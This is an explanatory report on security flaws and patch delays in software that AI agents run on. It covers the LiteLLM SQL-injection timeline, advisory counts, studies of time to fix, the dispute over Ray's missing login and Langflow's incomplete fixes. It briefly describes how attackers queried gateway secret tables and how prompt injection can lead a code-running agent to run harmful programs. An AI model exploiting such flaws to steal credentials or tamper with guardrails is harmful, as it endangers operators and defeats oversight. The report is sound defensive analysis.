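# Patch delays and exploitation in the software that AI agents run on

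## What software do AI agents run on, and how are patching delays measured?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. It might search a database, edit a file, send an email or run code, then use the result to choose the next step. The model only produces text, so ordinary software carries text to and from it, runs the commands, stores the passwords and keeps the records. Much of this software is open source and only a few years old. Like all software, it has vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider do things the operator never meant to allow.

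The maintainers of a program fix a vulnerability by releasing a corrected version, or patch, which every organisation that uses the program must then install. Both steps take time, and attackers can exploit the vulnerability during either. Companies often build safeguards for AI agents into the software the agents run on, such as filters on what a model may receive or produce, logs of what it did, and limits on which tools it may use. An attacker who gets into that software may be able to tamper with these safeguards as well as steal data.

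### The layers under an agent

An agent framework, such as PraisonAI, CrewAI or Langflow, is a code library or platform for building programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools. In a loop, the framework sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and the framework runs that tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Tools usually run with the framework's own permissions on the machine. An attacker who takes over the framework gets those permissions and any API keys (long secret strings that programs use as passwords) in its settings.

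Workflow tools, such as n8n, Flowise and Kestra, chain model calls, data sources and other services into automated processes. One process might read each incoming support email, have a model draft a reply, and save the exchange in a customer database. It runs unattended, so the tool must store valid credentials for the mailbox, the database and the model provider.

An AI gateway is a server between applications and model providers. The most important one in this section is LiteLLM, BerriAI's open-source gateway. Developers and companies use it to manage keys and costs in one place and to switch providers without rewriting their code, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. The operator gives the gateway the real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and the gateway issues "virtual keys" to staff and applications.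 It checks the virtual key on each request, applies any spending limit, and forwards the request under the real key. LiteLLM's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also lists logging and guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs). LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* introduced sets of tools with their own permissions, which operators manage from the gateway.

Organisations that run a model on their own hardware need a model server, such as vLLM, Ollama or LMDeploy, to load the model and answer requests to it. Commercial providers run this software for their customers. A model server tends to hold fewer passwords than a gateway, but it handles every prompt and answer in readable form and controls expensive processors.

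Tool connectors join the agent to outside services. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for describing tools to a model and passing calls to them. A connector needs a login for its service, such as a code repository or a calendar. These logins are sometimes stored outside the connector. LiteLLM's *v1.83.7-stable*, the notes for an April 2026 release, announced that the gateway could now store a separate access token for each end user of an MCP service.

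All of this software depends on general-purpose libraries for serving web pages, reading files and connecting to databases. A flaw can arise in how these libraries interact with the agent software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes such a case. LiteLLM's access check relied on Starlette, a web library, to identify which page a caller wanted. Under specific conditions, a caller could make the check get the page wrong and reach management pages without logging in.

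The layers overlap, which makes exposure hard to count. LiteLLM is both a gateway and a library that developers use in their own programs, and its PyPI page lists OpenHands and OpenAI's Agents SDK among the projects that have adopted it. In November 2026, pepy.tech's *litellm* page showed about 97 million downloads in 30 days. That figure includes automated builds, which may download the same package many times a day, and it does not separate people who run the gateway from people who only use the library.

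### From mistake to attack

A vulnerability starts when a programmer writes it into the code, usually without noticing, and it can sit there for years before anyone finds it. Outside researchers, unlike criminals, will normally report it to the maintainers in private. The maintainers check the report, correct the code and release a new version. In an open-source project, anyone can see the correction as soon as it enters the public repository, and a skilled reader can sometimes use it to identify the original mistake.

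Someone, usually a maintainer, then publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected and fixed versions. Public databases copy the advisory. Scanning tools compare those databases with the software an organisation uses and raise an alert when they find a match. The organisation then has to test and install the fixed version. An attack can come at any point after the faulty version ships.

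Security researchers describe the delays with a few intervals:

- Time to fix runs from the private report of a flaw to the release of a version that removes it.
- Time to deploy runs from that release to the day a given operator installs it.
- Time to exploit runs from public disclosure to the first known attack. Some researchers start this clock at the release of the fix instead. The number is negative if the attack came first.
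- The exposure window is the period in which attackers can use a flaw and a given installation still has it.

Each flaw has a single time to fix and time to exploit, but its time to deploy and exposure window differ for every installation. One flaw therefore has thousands of values for each of the last two measures, and any published figure for them is an average or a snapshot.

Time to exploit is measured to the first known attack, which may not be the first attack. Security companies monitor their customers' systems, and some also run honeypots, deliberately vulnerable machines put online to observe attacks. The statistics omit earlier attacks on unmonitored machines, so the true interval may be shorter than the measured one but cannot be longer. The start of the exposure window is even harder to date, because outsiders rarely learn when an attacker first knew of a flaw. For a zero-day,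 a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, the window opens before operators have a patch to install.

### Records, scores and lists

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry for one known vulnerability. Each record has a unique number, which lets separate databases and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, is one of the organizations that assign these numbers, and it can reserve one well before it publishes the record.

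The usual severity score is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability.

Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) fill that gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one, and the company VulnCheck keeps a larger one. A flaw qualifies for CISA's catalogue when there is reliable evidence that an attacker is using it against real organisations, according to *BOD 22-01*, the order to federal agencies that set up the catalogue. CISA (2026) issued a successor order, BOD 26-04, in June. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They weigh four factors, including whether the public can reach the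 system and whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue.

### One LiteLLM flaw on several clocks

In April 2026 the maintainers of LiteLLM disclosed a flaw, now numbered CVE-2026-42208, in how the gateway checks virtual keys. When looking up a key, the gateway put the caller's text directly into a database command instead of passing it separately as data. Callers could therefore insert their own commands, a type of flaw called SQL injection. This required no login because the flaw was in the login check itself. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026), a record in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a CVSS score of 9.3 on the current version of the scale and 9.8 on the previous one.

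The start of this flaw can be dated in two ways. *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis by the security testing company Bishop Fox, traced the unsafe database command to version 1.81.15 or earlier. Outsiders without a key could not reach that command until version 1.81.16, when the developers added a feature that looks up extra details about failed requests. Version 1.81.16 is listed in the advisory as the first vulnerable version.

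Tencent's YunDing Security Lab found the flaw. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, confirm that the report came through the project's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, and that the team released a fix before it published the advisory. They do not give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot work out how long the team took to fix the flaw after receiving it.

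The later dates are easier to establish. LiteLLM's list of changes for a release candidate, a trial build that precedes the stable version, includes the fix alongside batches of work labelled 10 and 11 April, so the corrected code was public around the middle of the month. Bishop Fox dates the stable release, 1.83.7, to 18 April. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), the report from the cloud security company Sysdig that first described an attack, dates the advisory on the project's GitHub page to 20 April at 21:14 UTC. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* also gives 20 April. Bishop Fox dates the advisory to 25 April, which fits no other source and is probably an error.

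The flaw entered GitHub's central Advisory Database only on 24 April at 16:17 UTC. OSV's copy, *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), gives the same time. Sysdig recorded the first exploitation attempt on 26 April at 04:24 UTC.

The official records came later. GitHub had reserved the CVE number on 25 April but published the record only on 8 May, the day CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue. Python's own advisory database did not list the flaw until 29 June (OSV, 2026). Any of these dates could be taken as the disclosure date.

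| Start of the clock | Date in 2026 (UTC where a time is given) | Time to the first known attempt | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release candidate with the fix | about 11 April | about two weeks | LiteLLM |
| Stable release 1.83.7 | 18 April | seven to eight days | Bishop Fox |
| Advisory on the project's page | 20 April, 21:14 | 5 days 7 hours | Clark |
| Entry in GitHub's Advisory Database | 24 April, 16:17 | 36 hours 7 minutes | OSV |
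| CVE record | 8 May, 03:38 | minus 12 days | CIRCL |
| Entry in Python's advisory database | 29 June, 11:50 | minus 64 days | OSV |

The 36-hour figure is the one that spread. The Hacker News (2026) reported exploitation "within 36 hours of the bug becoming public knowledge", although the advisory had by then been on the project's page for more than five days. Clark openly chose the later starting point because alerting tools such as GitHub's Dependabot draw on the central database, so most defenders would have heard nothing before 24 April. The 36-hour figure is right for operators who rely on those tools. Those who followed the project's security page had more than five days before exploitation, and those who installed every stable release on the day it came out had at least a week.

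It is a poor measure of the attacker's speed, though, because nobody knows when the attacker started work. They could have read the advisory on 20 April or spotted the fix in the public code before that.

Negative exploitation times also need care. A fix had been available for about a week when the attack came, so on the known evidence it was not a zero-day, even though it came 12 days before the CVE record. Two studies could count the same attack as minus 12 days and plus a day and a half, both using defensible rules. Comparing exploitation times across studies means little without knowing which date each study used.

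The flaw had no CVE number when it entered GitHub's database, and it was not in CISA's KEV catalogue when the first known attempt to exploit it came. Clark concludes that organisations whose alerts depend on either would not have learned of the flaw in time. CISA gave federal agencies until 11 May to act. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), also records this date. An agency that installed the patch on 11 May had a time to deploy of 23 days, 15 of them after the first known attempt.

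Operators who saw the new version in April had little reason to upgrade quickly. The fix is one of more than seventy entries in LiteLLM's changelog for 1.83.7, where it is described in technical terms and not marked as a security fix. The release also added features and changed performance measurements in a way that could break existing monitoring dashboards, and LiteLLM advised operators to review those before upgrading. Some operators may also have been wary of any new version because an attacker had uploaded malicious releases of the package to PyPI less than a month earlier, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

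The advisory did offer a stopgap, a single setting that cuts off the path to the faulty command. After reading the source code, Bishop Fox judged that a second path stays open in some specially hardened installations, but it did not test that path.

### What the attacker wanted, and what happened to the data

Over about twenty minutes, the attacker sent 17 database queries, each aimed at one of three tables that hold the gateway's secrets: the virtual keys, the stored credentials for model providers, and the gateway's configuration, which typically includes the database password and the master key. A second burst came from a neighbouring internet address 21 minutes later. The attacker ignored the tables of users and teams. The first query got the capital letters in one table's name wrong, and the fourth tried the same table again with the exact spelling that LiteLLM uses internally. Clark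 infers that the attacker had read the project's published database layout or had help from a language model. But the requests ended in a crude catch-all query, which looked to Clark like an automated tool reaching the end of its list.

Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key or create a new one on the systems it watched. Clark leaves open whether the attacker failed to get a usable key or got one and did not use it.

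Bishop Fox's tests suggest that queries like those Sysdig recorded would have returned no data, because the gateway sent back the same refusal whatever the database found. The flaw was still dangerous. Bishop Fox confirmed on a test installation that its commands reached the database, and it judged that a more patient method could recover the whole table of virtual keys. In the standard setup it tested, the gateway's database account had full administrative rights, enough to change budgets and permissions as well as read them.

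The two companies also disagree about what a thief would gain. Clark treats a stolen virtual key as immediately usable from anywhere. Bishop Fox says LiteLLM stores virtual keys only as hashes, scrambled values that are very hard to turn back into the originals, so a copy of that table would mainly reveal each key's owner and budget. Hashing cannot protect provider credentials, because the gateway has to send them to OpenAI or Anthropic in their original form, but encryption might.

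CISA's KEV entry does not establish whether anyone lost data. CIRCL's record carries the label "successful exploitation" with 80 per cent confidence, but the label's only source is the KEV entry, which identifies no victim and lists ransomware use as unknown. Operators would struggle to find out from their own logs, because an attack leaves entries that look the same as those from a badly configured client. Dholakia and Jaffer published a query for searching the database's history and recommended it to anyone whose gateway had been reachable from an untrusted network. Clark advised those operators to assume a break-in and replace every key.

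## How many flaws are reported in agent software, and how long do maintainers take to fix them?

The LiteLLM flaw is one of hundreds that researchers have reported in agent software since the start of 2025. Exact counts are hard to get because the public databases have no field for AI. Each entry gives the package, the affected versions, the severity and the type of mistake, but readers have to work out whether the package is related to language models.

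Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's Advisory Database for words such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 packages. About two-thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical. They then checked what each package does and found that 84, with 226 advisories, run models, manage prompts or build agents. Another 16, with 34 advisories, are often used alongside such software but have other uses too. The remaining 33 had nothing to do with language models. The number of relevant advisories is therefore 226, or 260 if the 16 packages with other uses are included.

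Advisories then became more frequent. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* covers all 1,352 advisories for Python packages that GitHub reviewed and published between January and June 2026. AI tools accounted for 347 of them, and their share rose from 16 per cent in January to 34 per cent in June. Shifat and colleagues had found 162 Python advisories in thirteen months. The two counts use different inclusion rules, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that the monthly rate more than quadrupled.

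The agent framework PraisonAI accounts for much of this, with 120 advisories in the half-year, 38 of them on a single day in June. When Costa excluded them, the monthly count for the other AI tools still rose from 16 to 47, spread over 20 projects. Without PraisonAI, the half-year total is 227, or about 18 per cent of the remaining Python advisories. Costa puts 71 per cent of the AI advisories in the high or critical range, against 45 per cent of the others. Her figures imply roughly 64 per cent for AI tools other than PraisonAI.

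A project can have many advisories because its code is bad or because people have searched it thoroughly. Many of PraisonAI's advisories trace a flaw line by line from the attacker's input to the dangerous command, in much the same style, and Costa concludes that someone audited the project systematically. She could not tell from the records whether an AI system did the audit. People are also searching harder for flaws in all software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the number of CVE records for all software rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The counts are therefore a poor guide to whether agent software is getting worse, but they do show how many fixes operators have to keep up with.

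Counts based on CVE numbers may be too low, because a fifth of the AI advisories in Costa's data had no CVE number, twice the rate for other Python packages. Costa works for Safety, a company that sells a database that includes flaws without CVE numbers, but anyone can check the figure against GitHub's public data.

### Familiar mistakes

Nearly all of these flaws are of types that programmers knew long before language models. Shifat and colleagues looked for new types of coding error and found none. Among the commonest are:

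- Code injection, where the software runs text from an outsider as program code. Command injection is the same mistake with operating-system commands.
- Path traversal, where a caller who should see only one folder can name a file outside it.
- Missing authentication, where a server never asks who is calling, and missing authorisation, where it asks but doesn't check what that caller may do.
- Server-side request forgery, where an outsider gets a server to fetch something from an internal network that the outsider can't reach directly.
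- Cross-site scripting, where a web page runs an attacker's script in another user's browser.
- Unsafe deserialisation, where a program rebuilds stored data from a file and runs instructions hidden in it.

In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 flaws in the 50 agent projects with the most stars on GitHub, using CVE records, the projects' own advisories and public discussion threads. The table compares their breakdown with the two larger counts.

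| Kind of flaw | Shifat and colleagues: 295 advisories | Costa: 347 Python advisories | Shen and colleagues: 221 flaws in 50 agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Path traversal | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Authentication and authorisation | outside the top ten | about 30% | 16% |
| Server-side request forgery | outside the top ten | 9% | 9% |
| Cross-site scripting | 6% | not given | 9% |
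| Unsafe deserialisation | 7% | not given | 1% |

The differences partly reflect how each team sorted the flaws. Shifat and colleagues used narrow categories, so several kinds of access-control mistake could each miss the top ten even if they were common in total. They also split command injection into two categories, with 22 and 19 cases, which together outnumber code injection. The samples differ too, because the 50 projects that Shen and colleagues chose are agents, which run code far more often than the average AI package.

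Costa attributes the access-control flaws to developers putting these tools on the network before working out who should be allowed to do what. That fits how many of these tools developed. A framework that one programmer runs on a laptop hardly needs a login, but once a company runs the same code as a shared service, anyone who can reach it may be able to use every tool the agent has. Shen and colleagues also saw developers put core features first and neglect permissions.

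The types of flaws also differ between layers. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu) compared 21 advisories for applications such as Open WebUI, a chat interface, with 29 for the software that runs models, mainly vLLM and llama.cpp. In the applications, the most common problems were server-side request forgery and cross-site scripting. In the model-running software, ten flaws let an attacker crash or stall the service and seven let one run code. Parts of that software are written in C or C++, where a small memory-handling mistake can give an attacker control. Some of the flaws were in the code that reads model files, so an attacker could build a malicious model and wait for someone to download and load it. This is a concern because many people get their models from strangers.

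*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers checked the flaws and found 41, or 1.4 per cent, that an attacker could exploit only through something a language model did. In 20 of those, the model wrote code or an expression that the software then ran. Slightly more than half of the 41 were critical.

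Shen and colleagues found a much higher share, classing 82 of their 221 flaws, or 37 per cent, as specific to agents. Much of the gap comes from differences in the samples. The 230 components include general machine-learning libraries that never let a model choose an action. Shen and colleagues also used a broader definition, counting flaws in how an agent loads prompts or reference documents, some of which can be exploited without involving a model. Ma and colleagues left out any case they weren't sure of. By either count, most of the flaws are ordinary programming errors that a maintainer can fix with an ordinary patch.

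### When running code is the feature

Code injection is an awkward category here because many of these tools exist to run code. A data-analysis agent, for example, writes a short program, runs it and reads the result. If an attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection), the agent may write and run a harmful program even though the software is working as its developers intended. Passing a model's output to a tool without proper checks was the most common cause of the flaws that Shen and colleagues studied, accounting for 52 of 221.

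Some developers see little point in trying to fix such flaws. When someone reported that a component of Langflow could run arbitrary Python, a developer answered, "I don't think any update on this component is worth it". The developer argued that there were too many ways out of a sandbox, so administrators should not let clients run code. A LlamaIndex developer said of a feature that turns plain-language questions into database commands, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and held that the people building on LlamaIndex were responsible for using it safely. MetaGPT's agent has to run the software it writes in order to test it, which its developers described as a trade-off between security and functionality.

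They have a point, because a filter strict enough to stop every harmful program would also stop many useful ones. Ma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they had AI coding agents repair flaws of this kind. In their analysis of the failures, 72 per cent of the generated patches on average passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the software still worked, but not both. But leaving the matter to the people who install the software assumes that they know the risk and have the skill to contain it.

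The LiteLLM gateway lets operators write guardrails as custom code. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a logged-in attacker could use that feature to run commands with full administrative rights on the gateway's machine. Wiz found the flaw, now CVE-2026-59821, by having Anthropic's Claude Code search LiteLLM's source for features that pass user input to something that executes it. The attack requires a login, but nearly one in ten of the roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways that Wiz scanned accepted a default master key or required no key.

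### How long fixes take in software generally

Time to fix is hard to measure because most projects don't publish when a flaw was privately reported to them. The Zero Day Initiative does publish this date. It buys reports of flaws from researchers, passes them on to the software's makers, and gives them 120 days to release a fix.

Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, leaving out any that credited an AI system. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days. The deadline probably explains why the median stayed so steady, since vendors seem to finish shortly before it. The most recent quarter had the highest median, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so it may be an anomaly.

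Google's Chrome developers fix flaws faster. Their median time to fix a flaw reported by an outsider was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report credited an AI system, the fix took 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues do not establish why, but those reports may have been clearer or more urgent, or may have included a suggested repair.

All these medians cover flaws that someone did fix. Many reports never get that far, and the share that does depends heavily on how they arrive. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes:

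| How the reports reached the maintainers | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing built into the project's own work | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports | Google's Project Zero | 376 | 93% |
| Selected reports | Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Selected reports | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
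| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94 per cent of the flaws from selected reports and OSS-Fuzz, but only 5 to 26 per cent of those reported in bulk. Low fix rates are not limited to AI-generated reports. Flaws reported by syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel that predates language models, were fixed at no higher a rate. Some of the bulk reports may have been wrong or trivial, and recent ones have had less time to get a fix. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to how reports arrive. Still, a small project that suddenly gets a hundred reports needs time to read them as well as to fix the flaws.

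### How long fixes take in agent software

No study gives a median time to fix for agent software as a whole. The closest data come from Shen and colleagues, who studied 50 popular projects that may have more people to handle reports than the average project. For the 159 flaws that developers acted on, the median delay was 11 days and the mean was 30. A quarter took two days or less, a quarter took 50 days or more, and the slowest took 209.

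The 11-day median leaves out 62 of the 221 flaws (28 per cent), which developers had not dealt with. They ignored or disputed 52 of those reports, and in the other ten cases they acknowledged a risk but took no action. Counting the 62 as slower than all the rest puts the median for all 221 between 11 and 50 days, which is still quick compared with the Zero Day Initiative's figure of about 100 days.

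The 11 days also measure the time until developers respond, which may be before the flaw is fixed, because Shen and colleagues count any countermeasure. Sometimes developers only added a warning to the documentation or moved the risky code to a package labelled experimental. They used warnings for 25 flaws and experimental packages for 12, sometimes alongside other measures. In 43 of the 159 cases, an attacker could still exploit the flaw afterwards.

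Some of the flaws were disclosed in public GitHub threads, where attackers could read about them from the first day. Users were therefore exposed while the developers worked on a fix, even when they fixed the flaw quickly.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues report what seem to be much longer delays, but they count from the release of the first affected version, often long before anyone knew of the flaw. In their sample of 50 GitHub advisories up to June 2025, the median "time to fix" was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for the software that runs models, and the means were 234 and 504 days. These figures measure how long a flaw survived in the code, and most of that time may have passed before any maintainer heard about it.

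Those figures are unreliable even as a measure of how long flaws survived. Many advisories list only that every version before a certain one is affected. The team assumed that such flaws had been there since the project's first release, including 14 in model-running software. The longest delay, 2,340 days, can only come from Amazon's SageMaker library, because vLLM and llama.cpp were barely two years old. New projects can also pull the figures down. Open WebUI first appeared in February 2024, so none of its flaws could have survived longer than about 16 months by the end of the study. Earlier research on 698 Python packages, cited by Shifat and colleagues, found that flaws often took more than three years to be discovered.

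Gomez-Rangel and colleagues conclude that AI projects patch more slowly than traditional open-source projects, for which they cite an average of 40 days. They also cite averages of about two years for Chromium, the code base behind Chrome, and seven years for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Chrome's developers fix flaws reported by outsiders in about six weeks, so the two-year figure must include time when nobody knew of the flaws. Because the averages don't all start counting at the same point, we can't tell from this comparison whether AI projects are slow to patch.

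| Flaws covered | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative, 1,417 sampled advisories | report to the vendor | release of the fix | 96 to 119 days, depending on the year | Lbath and colleagues |
| Chrome, outside reports in 2026 | report | fix | 36 to 45 days | Lbath and colleagues |
| 50 agent projects, 159 flaws | report to the developers | any countermeasure, even a warning | 11 days | Shen and colleagues |
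| Applications built on language models | release of the first affected version | release of the fixed version | 41 days | Gomez-Rangel and colleagues |
| Software that runs models | release of the first affected version | release of the fixed version | 398.5 days | Gomez-Rangel and colleagues |

Published timelines for individual flaws could help show how long fixes take, but they are often incomplete. The standard GitHub advisory fields listed by Shifat and colleagues do not include the date a flaw was privately reported. Outsiders learn that date only if the finder or the maintainer publishes it. LiteLLM's account of its April flaw, for example, omits it.

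The share of flaws that get fixed at all is just as hard to measure. Costa checked 261 advisories for the AI packages with the most entries and found that 96 per cent listed a fixed version, including all 120 of PraisonAI's and all 78 of Open WebUI's. This shows that a small project can handle a large number of reports. But maintainers often publish an advisory only once they have a fix to announce, so such a count may miss the reports they ignored or rejected. Shen and colleagues also searched the public threads, which probably helps explain why they found so many flaws still open.

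Four of the 50 flaws that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied were unpatched, and all four were rated high or critical. They suggest that fixing three of them would need deep changes to the software, such as rebuilding how it puts together database queries. Elsewhere in the study, however, they count one of these three, in AnythingLLM, as patched. The fourth was in vLLM, whose maintainers had decided not to patch it. They thought an attacker could use the flaw only in an unusual set-up or in an old version of the engine that vLLM no longer ran by default.

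### Ray and the login that Anyscale left out

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python and machine-learning jobs across a group of computers, called a cluster. In August 2023, researchers at Bishop Fox found that two of Ray's interfaces, including its web dashboard, did not require a login. Anyone who could reach them over the network could submit jobs and run commands on every machine in the cluster. According to Bishop Fox, an attacker could also try to collect the cluster's cloud credentials in a typical installation on Amazon's cloud. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8.

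Anyscale, the company behind Ray, refused to call the missing login a flaw. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced that it had fixed four of five reported problems and explained why it had left this one alone. Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run anything and gains no extra power from the missing login. In its view, operators must instead use the network around the cluster to keep untrusted machines out. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give users a false sense of safety. Even so, it accepted that others might reasonably disagree and promised to add a login in a later release.

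The argument holds as long as every operator walls off the cluster, but many did not. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before Anyscale published its reasons. The attacks were still going on two years later. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that the security company Oligo discovered in November 2025. The attackers took over Ray clusters around the world and used them to find and seize more. They also used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, took data, and flooded other targets with traffic to knock them offline, according to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). They got in by submitting jobs through the open dashboard, much as a legitimate user would.

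A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could let attackers reach a copy of Ray behind a firewall. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page on the same laptop, the page could use the browser, which was already inside the firewall, to send commands to Ray. Ray had a check to block requests from browsers, but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Anyscale treated this one as a real flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0. It became public in November 2025. By August 2026, CISA had evidence that attackers were using it, and it gave federal agencies three days to act.

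Version 2.52.0 also added the promised login, about two years after Anyscale's announcement. Users' programs send a token, a secret string, with each request, but the login was off unless an operator turned it on. VulnCheck objected to that default and issued a second CVE record for it, with a severity of 9.3, in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. It had to withdraw the record at the request of MITRE, which oversees the CVE programme, because the default did not count as a vulnerability under the vendor's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The new record also overlapped with the one from 2023.

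That ruling gives vendors considerable influence over what the statistics include. If a company says its product was never meant to keep out unauthorized users, a missing access control may not count as a flaw, even if attackers often exploit it.

Anyscale's position on the missing login has become less clear. In February 2026, Ray's maintainers disclosed that a web page could delete jobs or shut down services through an exposed dashboard if the login was off. This is a milder consequence of the same missing login, but this time it received a CVE number and a fix, in version 2.54.0, according to Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package, versions [,2.54.0)* (2026).

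The original record is still open and labeled "disputed". NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* repeats the company's position that Ray belongs only in a strictly controlled network, and adds that users of version 2.52.0 or later can turn on the login. The description lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although the versions between 2.8.0 and 2.52.0 didn't have the login either.

The fix took more than two years if measured to the optional login, and longer if measured to a login that is on by default. Anyscale says there was nothing to fix. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters that run on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. With version 2.59, an operator who starts a cluster by hand and has no token yet still gets an open cluster, along with a warning.

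## How often does a published fix fail?

Time-to-fix figures measure the time until a corrected version is released, on the assumption that the correction works, but sometimes it doesn't. The maintainers may close the reported route to a weakness and miss a second route. The advisory may name a version that lacks the correction. Or the correction may exist only in the public code or a test build, so operators have no finished version to install.

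All of this happened in little more than a year to Langflow, a framework for building agents by connecting components on a screen.

### Langflow's first fix and the route it missed

Each Langflow component contains Python code that users can edit and the server runs. Anyone with an account can therefore run code on the server by design, and Langflow has no sandbox to contain it. In February 2025 the security company Horizon3 found that people without an account could do the same, because a function for checking users' code also ran parts of it and did not require a login. This flaw is CVE-2025-3248.

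Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February and then followed up with the developers through three other channels, according to the timeline in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025). The developers fixed the flaw in the public code on 5 March and released the fix in version 1.3.0 on 31 March, 37 days after the report. By 5 May, attackers were using the flaw and CISA had added it to the KEV catalogue.

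Version 1.3.0 required a login to use the function but did not stop the server from running the code. Sunkavally noted that an ordinary user could still exploit the function to become an administrator, though ordinary users could already do that in other ways. SecurityWeek's report that the fix had not fully eliminated the flaw is a little harsh, because the patch did keep outsiders away from the function. But the server would still run any code it received, so Langflow was safe only if every other way of sending it code also required a login.

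One route could not require a login because Langflow users can publish what they build, such as a chatbot, for anyone with the link to use without an account. In February 2026 the security researcher Aviral Srivastava found that the function behind these public pages also let visitors send a replacement for the whole workflow, with new code in it, which the server would run instead of the stored version. This flaw, CVE-2026-33017, gave outsiders the same control as the 2025 flaw.

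Srivastava writes on HackerNoon that a simple way to find such flaws is to look at what the developers have already fixed, then search for the same pattern in places they didn't check. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) lists the same oversight, a failure to check similar modules, among three common causes of incomplete kernel fixes.

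Requiring a login would have broken the public pages, so this time the developers had to stop visitors from supplying their own workflow. They added the fix to the public code on 10 March, 13 days after Srivastava's report, but closed the advisory without publishing it. Srivastava explained that without a published advisory there would be no CVE number and no automatic alerts, and the developers published it on 16 March. The maintainer in charge admitted that the security process was new to them.

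Whether the 2025 fix failed depends on how broadly one defines the weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) treats the two flaws as distinct because they are in different functions and need different fixes. The distinction matters less to an operator who installed 1.3.0 to keep strangers from running code on the server.

### The version that everyone called patched

The release notes for Langflow 1.8.2, the next stable release after the advisory, mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both NVD and GitHub's Advisory Database listed that version as safe. But the maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, and 1.9.0 wasn't out yet. Users asked for a Docker image (a ready-to-run package) of 1.8.2 so that they could upgrade, and they soon got one.

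Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) checked this for the security company JFrog in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*. They read the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix, so they tried a public demonstration of the attack, which worked on both the PyPI package and the official Docker image. On 26 March they reported that every stable release of Langflow was still vulnerable. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and CISA had added it to its catalogue the day before.

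Engelberg and Ouzan advised users to uninstall Langflow and install its nightly build, which the project makes from its latest unfinished code. The demonstration attack failed against the build they tested, 1.9.0.dev18. So operators had to choose between a stable version with a vulnerability that attackers were exploiting and a build that the developers did not yet consider ready.

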